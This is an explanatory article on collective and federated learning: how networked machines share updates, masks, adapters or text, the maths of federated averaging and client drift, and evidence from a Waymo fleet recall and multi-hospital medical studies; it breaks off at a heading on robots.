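# Collective learning across networked machines: benefits, risks and public attitudes

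## What collective learning is and where it is used

In computing, collective learning is any arrangement in which one machine's learning changes the knowledge or behavior of other machines. Phones use it to improve one another's typing suggestions, and hospitals use it to build a diagnostic model together while each keeps its own patient records. Its best-known form is federated learning, in which each device trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the resulting changes to the model.

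A flood in San Antonio, Texas, gives a simple example. On 20 April 2026 an empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but drove on. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*. The same day Waymo put new limits on all 3,791 vehicles in its driverless fleet. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them out of conditions in which they were more likely to meet a flooded high-speed road, as it explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The accident in San Antonio therefore changed the rules for cars in other cities, including Phoenix and Miami.

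This is a rather manual form of collective learning, since people at Waymo drew the lesson and wrote the new limits. The lesson was also incomplete. In May a storm flooded Atlanta before the weather service had sent its flash-flood advisory, one of the signals Waymo relies on. Waymo told the AJC that one car there needed recovery and "a handful" of others were held up (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxi got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). On 18 November Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during another storm, CBS News reported (*Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Several of its cars had blocked traffic on flooded San Francisco streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Even when a fix reaches every car in a day, its value depends on how well it works. The shared software that let one remedy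 reach every car had also given them all the same fault, and Waymo estimated in the recall filing that 100% of the vehicles had the defect.

### Models, parameters and updates

In most collective learning, a computer does the learning with a model. A model is a program whose behaviour depends more on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, than on rules a programmer wrote. The model behind a phone keyboard, for example, takes in the words typed so far and returns a probability for each possible next word. Changing the parameters changes these probabilities.

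Training is the process of finding good values for the parameters. The computer runs the model on some examples and measures how wrong the answers are. It then works out the gradient, which is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most reduce the error, and moves every parameter a small step that way. In symbols, with $w$ for the parameters, $F(w)$ for the average error and $\eta$ for the step size, one step is

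$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla F(w)$$

The minus sign is there because the gradient $\nabla F$ points uphill, towards more error. Training repeats this step thousands of times or more. An update is the total change to $w$ that a participant (a device or organisation in the scheme) computes from its own data and sends out.

Learning is collective when one machine's experience leaves a lasting change in how others behave. A model trained once in a data centre and copied to a million phones falls outside this definition, because nothing that happens to one phone affects another. Most machine learning has worked this way, with parameters that can change during training but stay frozen during use. Machines that only coordinate also fall outside the definition. Warehouse robots may exchange positions all day to avoid collisions and finish the shift with exactly the skills they started with.

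### What the machines share

Raw data, such as camera frames, sensor logs and typed text, are the most direct thing to share, but also the bulkiest. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 96 robots practised tasks such as packing a phone into its box. The record of one packing attempt took up 1.58 gigabytes, and each robot sent one about every four minutes. For 96 robots, that comes to roughly 5 gigabits per second, which the experimenters' 30-gigabit link to their servers could carry. A phone that uploads one megabyte per second would need 26 minutes to send a single record. Almost any receiver can use raw data, whatever model it runs, but sharing them reduces privacy because the receiver gets everything the camera or keyboard recorded.

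Parameters and updates are usually far smaller than the raw data, and their size depends on the model, not on how much data it learned from. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017), which introduced federated learning, used a small test network with 199,210 parameters to read handwritten digits. At four bytes each, these parameters take up 0.8 megabytes, whether the device learned from ten digits or ten thousand. However, a machine with a different model generally can't use them. Sharing parameters or updates instead of raw data improves privacy, but the paper notes in a footnote that updates can still reveal what a user typed. In a simple model that works from word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user entered.

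A machine can also send a small add-on module and leave the main model unchanged. For language models, the usual example is low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them. One layer might have a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of parameters, or about 16.8 million numbers. The two matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. Another option is a mask, which selects the parts of a fixed network to use for a given task. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that ask one another for masks relevant to their current task. Both methods work only if the sender and receiver have the same underlying model. An eavesdropper gets fewer numbers from a module than from a full update, but those numbers still come from somebody's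 data.

Finally, machines can share text, such as a note on what went wrong last time or a "skill" in the form of written instructions or code. A useful note may take a few kilobytes, and two quite different models can both act on it if they share a language. Text carries a different privacy risk, because anyone who receives a note containing a customer's name can read the name without mounting an attack. However, a person can also read the note before it is sent, which nobody can do with 65,536 numbers.

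### Who sends to whom

Most systems use a central server. The server sends the current model to the participants, they send back updates, and the server combines these into a new model for the next round (how it does the combining is the subject of the next section). With 1,000 machines this takes 1,000 connections, and whoever runs the server has one place at which to inspect, reject or reverse a change. The server is also one place at which everything can break. CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, has an entry for a project named CollEdge that gives this as a reason to do without servers; according to the same entry, most current systems for learning on devices still depend on them. (It comes from a proposal for an alternative, so its authors have an interest in the servers looking bad.)

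In a peer-to-peer layout, machines send information directly to each other. If all 1,000 machines exchanged information with one another, there would be 499,500 pairs, and much of what they sent would be redundant. Soltoggio and colleagues discuss two ways of deciding which machines receive what. Machines can broadcast whatever they discover, which is fast but wasteful, or they can request knowledge when a task requires it, which saves bandwidth but means that a machine may never receive something useful because nothing prompted it to send a request. The network can lose a few peers with little damage, but no single participant can observe or correct the whole network.

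A compromise is to use hubs, each of which gathers what a local group has learned and exchanges the result with other hubs. Soltoggio and colleagues cite one such system that helps radiologists locate anatomical landmarks in scans. They expect that large collectives will need something similar, much as people need search engines to find things on the internet.

### Where the idea came from

Roboticists took up collective learning early. Around 2010 James Kuffner, then at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" for robots that store knowledge and run heavy computation on remote servers. At about the same time, the European RoboEarth project set out to build an online database from which one robot could download maps, object models and task instructions that another had uploaded.

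Federated learning came out of a different problem. McMahan and colleagues at Google wanted to train on what people type and photograph, data both too private and too large to collect comfortably. Earlier researchers had already averaged separately trained models, but inside data centres, with at most 16 workers on fast networks. Phones go offline, some hold far more data than others, and no one person's typing is representative of everybody's. This last property, called heterogeneous data, causes many of the problems discussed later. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones would take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, for a few rounds a day, at upload speeds of a megabyte per second or less. Because communication was so limited, they designed the method to do more computation on each phone and send less.

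Standard federated learning trains one model for one task. Shared experience lifelong learning (ShELL) removes that restriction. It builds on the Lifelong Learning Machines programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which tried to develop models that keep learning while in use instead of being frozen after training. The main obstacle was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network training on a new task tends to overwrite the parameters it learned for the old one. DARPA then called for research on machines that keep learning and also share what they learn. The 2024 article by Soltoggio and colleagues describes this vision most fully.

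They imagine a large number of separate machines, each of which learns for as long as it is in use and trades knowledge with the rest. Such a collective should learn many tasks faster than a single machine could, go on adding to its knowledge over time, and be sturdier because its members know different things. For this, each machine needs four abilities:

- to combine what it learns from its own sensors with what others send it, without forgetting;
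- to reuse that knowledge so as to pick up new tasks faster;
- to request specific pieces of knowledge, and to supply them;
- to organise its learning and communication with no central authority.

Soltoggio and colleagues also propose a way to measure whether sharing helps. They would compare $n$ machines with a single machine, either by how well each performs after the same amount of time or by how long each takes to reach the same level of performance. They expect the group's advantage to shrink once it has learned every task, because the lone machine keeps catching up. The learning curves in the article are illustrations that summarise trends in early studies. Nobody had built the full system, and basic questions such as what to share and when were still open. Existing work covered narrower parts of the problem. In one line of work, robots add each catastrophic action to a shared record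 so that their peers need not repeat it, which is close to what Waymo's staff did by hand.

### Where people use it

Collective learning was first used at large scale on phones. *Federated learning*, a guide by Shteyn, Kollnig and Inverarity (2023) for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, gave the examples of Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition on iPhones and news recommendations in the Brave browser. It described consumer apps as the most mature of the areas in which companies had deployed the method at scale.

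Schemes that link hospitals, banks or drug companies differ from those that run on phones. A phone scheme may have millions of participants under one company, whereas a hospital scheme may have five, each with its own lawyers. Shteyn and colleagues found that cross-organisation projects were only beginning to emerge in January 2023, with many pilots and few finished systems. They also concluded that privacy was not the strongest reason to adopt federated learning without further protections. Organisations more often wanted scale, better use of their computers, or a more accurate model. McMahan and colleagues had put more emphasis on privacy when they introduced the method.

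Vehicle fleets are now large. In May 2026, Waymo operated in 10 major cities and provided over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

Robot fleets remain mostly experimental, but the experiments grew quickly in 2026. In May, *Learning while Deploying* (2026) described 16 two-armed robots that improved one shared model across eight tasks, using both their own attempts and human interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95%. The 96-robot experiment followed in October, and its method shows how robots can learn from each other without an engineer writing down the lesson. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains the shared model more heavily on what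 the successful robots did in those moments. In tests on two robots that had contributed no data, the success rate for packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

That result needs some qualification because people still labelled every attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene afterwards, and all the robots were the same make and model. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of fleet size from that of data volume. Fleets of only eight robots made the shared model worse than its starting point on two of the tasks. The experimenters suggest that eight robots may not produce enough successes to cover the ways the model fails. If so, whether pooling helps or harms the model depends on how well the pooled experience covers those failures.

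AI agents are the newest case. They are AI systems, usually built around a language model, that use tools to take actions over many steps. They can share what they learn as text, through messages, shared memory files and libraries of written skills. An agent needs no training to use this text and can act on a note at the next step after reading it. Text is therefore probably the fastest channel, and the one with the fewest natural points for someone to check what is being shared.

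The table below pairs the main benefits with the risks that travel by the same route.

| Benefit | Risk through the same channel |
|---|---|
| One correction reaches a whole fleet within a day | One fault in the shared software is present in every machine at once |
| Participants send updates and keep their raw data | Updates can disclose some of the data behind them |
| Rare experience from one participant improves the model for all | False or faulty contributions from one participant damage the model for all |
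| Machines go on learning after release | People may find a bad lesson hard to remove once it has spread |
| Agents pass on useful notes and skills at once | Agents pass on errors and hostile instructions just as fast |

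## How many devices merge what they learn

The usual way to merge what many devices learn is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed for phones. It works in rounds:

1. The server selects a random fraction of the available participants.
2. Each selected participant downloads the current model.
3. Each trains its copy on its own data, often for several passes.
4. Each uploads its new parameters, or the change from the old ones, which comes to the same thing.
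5. The server takes a weighted average of the uploads. This average is the current model for the next round.

The more data a participant has, the more it counts. If participant $k$ has $n_k$ examples and finishes with parameters $w_k$, and the selected participants have $n$ examples between them, the new model is

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_k$$

Suppose three phones have 10, 30 and 60 examples, and local training sets one parameter to 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0 respectively. The new value, weighted by number of examples, is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 4.0 = 3.1, whereas an unweighted average would be 2.33. The server does the same for every other parameter, and all three phones start the next round with the new values.

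Averaging is only one option. *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) defines the merging step as a general function of all the local models, so a designer can use any rule. Plain averaging offers no protection against a bad upload. If the smallest phone sent 1,000 instead of 1.0, the result would be 103. A later section covers rules that resist this. Averaging does have a privacy advantage, because the server needs only a sum and secure aggregation can therefore hide the individual updates.

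Selecting every device in every round is wasteful. In one test by McMahan and colleagues, with 100 simulated devices and evenly mixed data, training took 50 rounds with one device per round, 18 with ten and 16 with all hundred. Going from ten devices to a hundred helped more when most devices held examples of only two digits, cutting the rounds from 206 to 97. Real phones take part only while charging, which makes the selection less random than it looks, since speakers of American and British English probably charge theirs at different times.

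### Why several local steps save communication

If each participant took a single gradient step on all its data, averaging would lose nothing. With $F_k$ for participant $k$'s average error and $F$ for the error over everybody's data,

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(w - \eta \nabla F_k(w)\right) = w - \eta \nabla F(w)$$

The right-hand side is the step that one computer holding all the data would take. However, computing it this way requires a full round of communication for every step. Federated averaging needs far fewer rounds because each participant takes many steps between uploads. The equation then no longer holds exactly, because after the first step each participant computes its gradient at a different point.

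McMahan and colleagues measured the savings in 2017 on two small problems. One model had to read handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, and the other had to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays with 54% accuracy. They spread each dataset over simulated devices, once evenly mixed and once unevenly. In the uneven versions, most devices in the digit test had examples of only two digits, and each device in the Shakespeare test had all the lines of one speaking role.

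| Data | Rounds with one step per round | Fewest rounds with many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, evenly mixed | 626 | 18 |
| Digits, sorted | 483 | 173 |
| Shakespeare, evenly mixed | 2,488 | 192 |
| Shakespeare, one role per device | 3,906 | 41 |

The digit model had 1.66 million parameters, or about 6.7 megabytes, and ten devices uploaded it in each round. On the evenly mixed data, the total upload therefore fell from about 42 gigabytes to 1.2. The devices also made fewer passes over their data, 360 (18 rounds of 20) against 626 for the slow method. The trade-off was much worse on the sorted digits, where they made 3,460 passes (173 rounds of 20), about seven times the slow method's 483. Some settings increased both uploads and passes. With five local steps per round, for example, training on the sorted digits took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as with one.

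In the Shakespeare experiments, by contrast, the uneven version was easier. McMahan and colleagues guess that this is because a few roles have very many lines, which makes long local training worthwhile. It may also matter that Hamlet and Ophelia speak much the same English, so training on either character's lines changes the model in roughly the same way. Devices that hold different digits have less in common.

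### When different data pull the models apart

Averaging separately trained models can miss the best value even when the model has only one parameter, $w$. Suppose two devices have equal amounts of data. The first device's error is $w^2$, which is smallest at 0, and the second's is $3(w-4)^2$, which is smallest at 4. The value with the lowest average error is 3, which is closer to the second device's best value because that device's error rises more steeply. But if both devices train until they reach their own best values, the server averages 0 and 4 and gets 2 in every round. If each device instead took one small gradient step per round, the average would settle at 3.

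Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this "client-drift" in *SCAFFOLD*. They prove that it persists even when every device takes part in every round and uses all its data at each step, so neither noise nor absent participants can be the cause. Federated averaging can counter the drift with smaller steps, but then it needs more rounds. In the worst cases that Karimireddy and colleagues construct, the error left after $R$ rounds is at least proportional to $G^2/R^2$, where $G$ measures how much the devices' gradients differ. Doubling $G$ therefore doubles the number of rounds needed for the same accuracy.

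One way to reduce the drift is to limit how far each device's model can move from the server's. FedProx, a method that Karimireddy and colleagues use for comparison, adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the two models. In the example above, a penalty of $(w - w_{\text{server}})^2$ moves the final answer from 2 to 2.4. A penalty nine times as strong moves it to 2.86, but each round then closes only 17.5% of the remaining distance instead of 62.5%. The penalty reduces the drift without removing it, and it slows training. McMahan and colleagues suggested a cruder limit, reducing the number of local steps late in training, after they saw too much local work make some runs stall or diverge.

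SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction instead. Each device keeps an estimate $c_i$ of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, $c$. In local training the device replaces its gradient $g_i$ with

$$g_i + c - c_i$$

This correction replaces the device's own pull with the group's average pull. At $w = 3$ in the example, the first device's gradient is 6, the second's is −6, and the average is 0. Both corrected gradients are then zero, so both devices stay at 3 however long they train. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) states more generally that, with the ideal correction, every device's corrected gradient is zero at the shared optimum, so all of them converge to the same point.

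The correction requires each device to send two sets of numbers the size of the model instead of one, and to keep its $c_i$ from one round to the next. A hospital that joins every round can do this easily, but it is awkward for a phone that may join only once. Some engineers evidently accept these demands even on slow links. *Federated learning for remote IoT over LPWAN* (2026) describes sensors that monitor the condition of structures over a low-power radio network. Each device had data from only one class, and the engineers chose SCAFFOLD because plain averaging works poorly on such data.

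Even a perfect correction finds only the best compromise. At $w = 3$ the first device has an error of 9, which it could reduce to 0 on its own. When participants need different models, personalisation is the better repair. Participants share some layers or modules, and each keeps the rest to itself. Soltoggio and colleagues cite an extension of federated learning that divides the parameters into a global part and a small part specific to each task. A phone keyboard could share the layers that hold general grammar and keep a last layer for its owner's slang. This division also determines which lessons reach other devices. A mistake in the private part harms only one device, but a new shared model from the server won't repair it.

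### Averaging without a server

Devices can also average directly with their neighbours, without a list of all the other devices. Engineers call this gossip. Suppose the three phones from the first example stand in a line and hold 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0. The first two average and both get 1.5. The second and third then average 1.5 and 4.0 and both get 2.75. Each exchange leaves the total at 7, so if the phones keep going they all approach 7/3, or 2.33. To get the weighted answer, each phone can average two numbers in the same way: its number of examples, and that number times its parameter. Dividing the second average by the first gives 3.1, as before.

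Gossip's weakness is that information moves one neighbour at a time, so the two ends of a long chain may run quite different models for many rounds, and a correction spreads no faster than the error did. Hubs shorten the path. If one hub combines the results from the first two phones and gets 1.75 from 40 examples, and another gets 4.0 from 60, combining the two hubs' results again gives 3.1. The hubs must also pass on their example counts, because a plain average of their results would be 2.875.

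A device may also learn better from some neighbours than from all of them. In *CollectiveFL* (2025), each device learns from a set of neighbours chosen because their models make decisions in a similar way to its own. It uses a set instead of the single best match in case one neighbour's data are biased. The method improved local learning in 55 of the 63 cases tested.

### Exchange on request

Agents can use masks to share what they have learned without averaging it. *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which every agent has the same backbone, a network of fixed random parameters. For each task, an agent learns a mask, which is a set of scores, one for every connection in the backbone. The network uses only the connections with positive scores. Because each task has its own mask, learning a new task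 can't overwrite an old one.

An agent that starts a task sends the others the task's label and its own performance so far. An agent that has seen the task before answers only if it performs at least 10% better. The first agent requests the mask from the best agent that answered and continues training from it. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of agents (132 messages for 12 agents, if each contacts all the rest), but the queries are tiny, and only one agent has to send a mask. A mask of ones and zeros takes 1/32 of the space of a backbone with 32-bit parameters. To keep training simple, the experimenters sent the full scores, which are larger.

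The arrangement tolerates bad connections well. In a simulation with 12 agents and 16 tasks, the experimenters blocked queries at random. When the number of queries that got out fell by half, from about 2,700 per agent to 1,360, the number of masks each agent received fell only from 28.4 to 27.5. At 136 queries per agent, each agent still received nearly 16 masks. An agent that gets no answer keeps learning by itself and queries again later.

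The weak point of the 2023 system is that it relies on task labels supplied by the experimenters, which real tasks don't have. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the label with a fingerprint that the agent computes from its own experience. The agent takes 128 recorded moments, each with a state, an action and a reward, and finds the closest overall match between them and 50 reference points that all agents share. It then requests masks from peers whose fingerprints are similar enough and whose performance is better than its own. The performance condition is needed because badly trained agents often produce similar fingerprints even when their tasks differ. Both conditions depend on figures that a peer reports about itself.

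The agent then blends the masks it receives with its own, and training adjusts the blend. At the start, its own mask has a weight of $0.5 + 0.5r$, where $r$ is its performance on a scale from 0 to 1, and the peers' masks split the remainder equally. An agent with a performance of 0.2 and masks from four peers gives its own a weight of 0.6 and each of theirs 0.1. An agent that does the task perfectly gives the others no weight, which limits how much a poor mask can harm it.

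### Merging robots that trained separately

A robot's policy is the model that turns what its sensors register into movements. Suppose several robots have each trained a policy alone, and their operator wants one policy with all their skills. Averaging the parameters can fail completely, even if the policies do exactly the same thing. Here is a very small network with two internal units:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

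The network's output always equals its input. Swapping its two units doesn't change this, but it changes the parameters from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1, both going into the units and coming out of them. Averaging the two versions makes every parameter 0, so the output is 0 for any input. Real networks have thousands of units in each layer, and nothing makes two separate training runs put them in the same order.

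Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, therefore put the units of each policy in a matching order before averaging the policies. Their method first averages all the policies into a rough reference. Each robot in a sample of the fleet then uses its own data to search for the reordering of its units that lets its policy blend best with the reference. The method averages the reordered policies into a better reference and repeats the process. The robots never exchange data. Their policies also carry information in memory from one moment to the next, so the reordering has to be consistent over time as well as between layers.

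Federated averaging usually works without first matching up the networks' units, and an experiment by McMahan and colleagues suggests why. They trained two networks to recognize digits, using separate sets of 600 examples, and then averaged them. The averaged network performed better than either original when both had started from the same random values, but badly when they had started from different ones. In federated averaging, all participants start each round from the same network, so their units have little time to fall out of alignment.

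Wang and colleagues also tried merging repeatedly during training, with each robot restarting from the merged policy. This method, which adds the reordering to federated averaging, did better than plain averaging. Performance declined only gradually as merges became less frequent. In simulation, one merged policy learned 50 manipulation tasks. A policy trained on all the data in one place still performed best, but merging is useful when there is too much data to move. Wang and colleagues estimate that sharing policies means sending megabytes a day, while sharing the data would mean sending terabytes.

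### Large models and deployed copies

The largest model in the 2017 experiments had about 5 million parameters. A fairly small language model today has 1.7 billion, or 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a phone that uploads a megabyte per second would need almost an hour to send it once. This upload time is the main reason to train small adapters, such as the low-rank modules from the previous section, and exchange only those. Nath and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that adapters could be used in place of their masks.

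Averaging adapters brings back the problem of the swapped units. A low-rank adapter changes the model by the product of two matrices. If each matrix were a single number, one device might learn 1 and 5 and another 5 and 1. Both have learned a change of 5, but if the server averages the first numbers and the second numbers separately, it gets 3 and 3, which multiply to a change of 9. The server can avoid this by multiplying before it averages, but the result may no longer fit in a small adapter, since combining ten adapters of width 8 can require a width of up to 80. Alternatively, all devices can freeze the same first matrix and train only the second. The averages then come out right, but each device can learn a narrower range of changes.

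A merged model can lose much of what each participant learned, even when the arithmetic is correct. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which several "writers" each taught a 1.7-billion-parameter language model a different share of a set of made-up facts. Before merging, two writers' versions could recall 56.4% of their own facts on average. Averaging the two changes reduced recall to 24.9%. Adding the changes at full strength instead gave 30.6%, but made the model much worse on a general test of text prediction. The paper describes two possible remedies. One trains each change to have no effect on neutral text, so that it interferes less with the others. The other is the federated averaging loop, in which all writers start each round from the same merged model.

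The fall in recall shows a general limit of averaging. Averaging keeps the lessons that most participants' data support and cancels the noise, but it reduces a fact learned by only one participant to a fraction of its strength. It also weakens rare mistakes, and it cannot distinguish them from rare facts.

Some of the 2026 work avoids the problem by pooling experience instead of parameters. In both robot experiments from the previous section, the fleet sends its recordings to a central computer, which trains one model and sends it back. *Learning while Deploying* still had to deal with averages when estimating how well an action will turn out. A single expected value can hide an action that usually fails but sometimes works very well, so the system learns the whole range of outcomes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also drops the fixed rounds. Robots send in attempts whenever they finish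 them, and different robots may be running different versions of the model at the same time. With 96 robots, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but the rest of the fleet carried on, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) applies a similar loop to text. The deployed model collects records of its interactions on the user's side, and the system extracts lessons from them. A server trains these lessons into the model's parameters and sends out the new model, which collects the next records. The paper predicts a "virtuous cycle" in which better models produce better records. The reverse could presumably happen too, since a model that has learned a bad habit produces the records for its own next round of training. In the 96-robot experiment, operators provide a check on this. They label each attempt, and the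 fleet can copy actions only from attempts they mark as successes.

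## What machines gain by sharing

A shared model learns from more data than any one participant has, but most of that data comes from other participants. Whether a participant gains depends on how much data it already has and how much that data differs from everyone else's.

### When pooling beats learning alone

Suppose a hospital wants to know how long its own patients take, on average, to recover from an operation. Individual recovery times vary around the hospital's true average with variance $s^2$ (the average squared distance from the mean). If the hospital averages $n$ of its patients, its estimate has an error variance of $s^2/n$. It could instead use the average over $K$ hospitals with $n$ patients each. Chance then contributes only $s^2/(Kn)$, but the hospitals' true averages also differ from one another, with variance $t^2$, and more data don't make that difference go away. As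 an estimate for this one hospital, the shared average has an error variance of roughly

$$t^2 + \frac{s^2}{Kn}$$

Take $s^2 = 100$ and $t^2 = 2$, so that a typical patient is about 10 days from the hospital's average and a typical hospital about 1.4 days from the overall average. The error variances are then:

| Patients per hospital | Own average | Average over very many hospitals | Best mix of the two |
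|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 1.43 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 |

The break-even point is $s^2/t^2$, or 50 patients, so the hospital should use the shared average if it has 20 patients and its own average if it has 200. Adding more hospitals soon makes little difference. At 20 patients each, ten hospitals give an error of 2.5, a hundred give 2.05 and a thousand give 2.005.

The last column weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance. A hospital with 20 patients would give its own average 29% of the weight, and one with 200 would give it 80%. Personalised models aim for a similar compromise. Nobody knows $t^2$ in advance, so a hospital has to test whether the shared model fits its own patients. Real models also have many parameters, and client drift can add error, so the formula can guide expectations but can't predict a particular result.

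### Hospitals

In 2020, hospitals on four continents trained a model called EXAM to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 symptoms would need one and three days after reaching the emergency department. The 20 institutions had 16,148 cases between them, each with a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) compared EXAM with models that each institution trained on its own cases, but not with a model trained on pooled data.

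The measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who needed a treatment than to one who didn't (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For the one-day prediction, the local models averaged 0.795 on their own institutions' test patients, and the shared model averaged 0.920. On test patients from all the institutions, the local models averaged only 0.667. The first comparison matters more to a hospital that wants a model only for its own patients.

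EXAM also did well at three Massachusetts hospitals that had taken no part in the training. At the largest, it flagged 95% of the patients who would be on a ventilator or dead within 24 hours and cleared 88% of the others. However, the model learned from the oxygen that patients received, and early in the pandemic many doctors gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution. Nvidia, whose software the institutions used, organised the study.

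*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) again compared sharing with local models, using data on 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals in Brazil. Sharing raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a small neural network and by 0.053 for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The gain was only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simple linear method.

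The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.368 in AUC with the random forest, enough to turn a useless model into a good one. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.63, because the researchers tested the models on only a fifth of each hospital's patients, or about 17 at this one. At the two largest hospitals, the local neural network and the local linear model did slightly but significantly better than the shared ones, as the formula predicts. At a hospital in Luziânia, the shared neural network lowered the AUC by 0.088, which Wichmann and colleagues attribute to differences between that hospital's data and the data from elsewhere. For most of the 21 hospitals, the confidence interval included zero.

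The random forest was the safest of the three, with an average improvement at 16 hospitals. Each hospital grew trees in proportion to its number of patients, and the server combined all 550 into one forest without averaging any parameters. If one hospital's patients are unusual, the other hospitals' trees can outvote its trees, whereas averaging would blend its oddities into every hospital's parameters.

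A much larger federation worked on glioblastoma, a brain cancer so rare that no single hospital sees many cases. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model on scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites to outline the tumour. They scored each outline by its overlap with an expert's, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. On patients the sites had held back for testing, the score for the part of the tumour relevant to surgery improved by 33%, from 0.62 to about 0.82. The score for the whole tumour improved by 16% according to the paper's results, although its abstract gives 23%.

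The gain was measured against a public model trained on only 231 cases, so it mostly shows that a lot of data is better than very little. Most of the improvement had come by the halfway stage, when the federation had 2,471 cases from 35 sites. Increasing this to 6,314 cases made no significant difference on patients from outside hospitals. One reason may be that the halfway model already differed from the experts no more than experts differ from each other, which left little to improve or even to measure.

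Pati and colleagues also had the four largest contributors each train a model separately, then combined the four models' answers. The final shared model was not significantly better than the combined answers. Four large hospitals that pool only their models' answers may therefore do about as well as 71 that train a model together for months, which is weaker support for collaboration than the researchers' conclusion that even large sites can benefit from it.

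Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026) studied anal cancer, another rare disease, in *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*. They trained shared models on data from 1,428 patients at 14 centres and tested them on 277 patients from two others. They scored the models with the C-index, which is similar to AUC but measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two patients will have an event first. A model trained at one centre with 210 patients scored 0.60 for survival, 0.70 for local control of the tumour and 0.62 for its spread to other organs. The shared models scored 0.72, 0.75 and 0.79. The 0.79 was probably lucky, because only 30 of the 277 patients had a tumour that spread, and the average score for spread was 0.66 when the researchers left out each of the 14 centres in turn and tested on it.

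### How close sharing comes to pooled data

A model trained at a single hospital is often easy to beat. A model trained on all the data in one place is a harder comparison, but few of the studies could make it because the law or the hospitals did not allow the data to be pooled. Pati and colleagues rely on their own earlier simulations, in which federated learning did almost as well as pooled training on the same task.

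*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (2026) compared federated models with models trained on pooled data and models trained at single sites, using records of 22,234 people with HIV from six sites in five countries. The models predicted death within one year, death within three years, tuberculosis and AIDS-related cancers. Federated models performed nearly as well as pooled ones and much better than single-site ones. A site's gain depended on its size and how much it differed from the others, and further training on local data often helped.

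*Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* (2026) compared the three kinds of training on data from 9,648 Danish patients in five regions and from 46,570 people in the SHARE survey, which covers 27 countries. The first two rows below give the share of the variation in patients' outcomes that each model explained.

| Data and measure | Average local model | Pooled data | Federated |
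|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, linear model | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Denmark, random forest | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| SHARE, accuracy | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| SHARE, AUC | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Federated training beat pooled training in three of the four rows, though all the differences are small. There is no obvious reason why keeping data apart would in itself improve a model, so the advantage probably comes from some difference in how the researchers built or tested the models. Still, leaving the data where they were did little harm to performance here.

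Sometimes every model performs poorly. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* (2026) trained models to detect from scans whether pancreatic cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It describes pooled training as the strongest approach and claims that its federated method recovers much of the benefit. On the test patients from Berlin, however, the pooled model had a balanced accuracy of 0.55, where 0.50 is guessing, and none of the five federated versions got above 0.50. One reached exactly 0.50 by predicting that the cancer had spread in every patient, and the paper's own method scored 0.42. The published rates imply only 32 test patients, so these results are weak evidence about which method is best, but they don't support the paper's claim about its federated method either.

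### Robots

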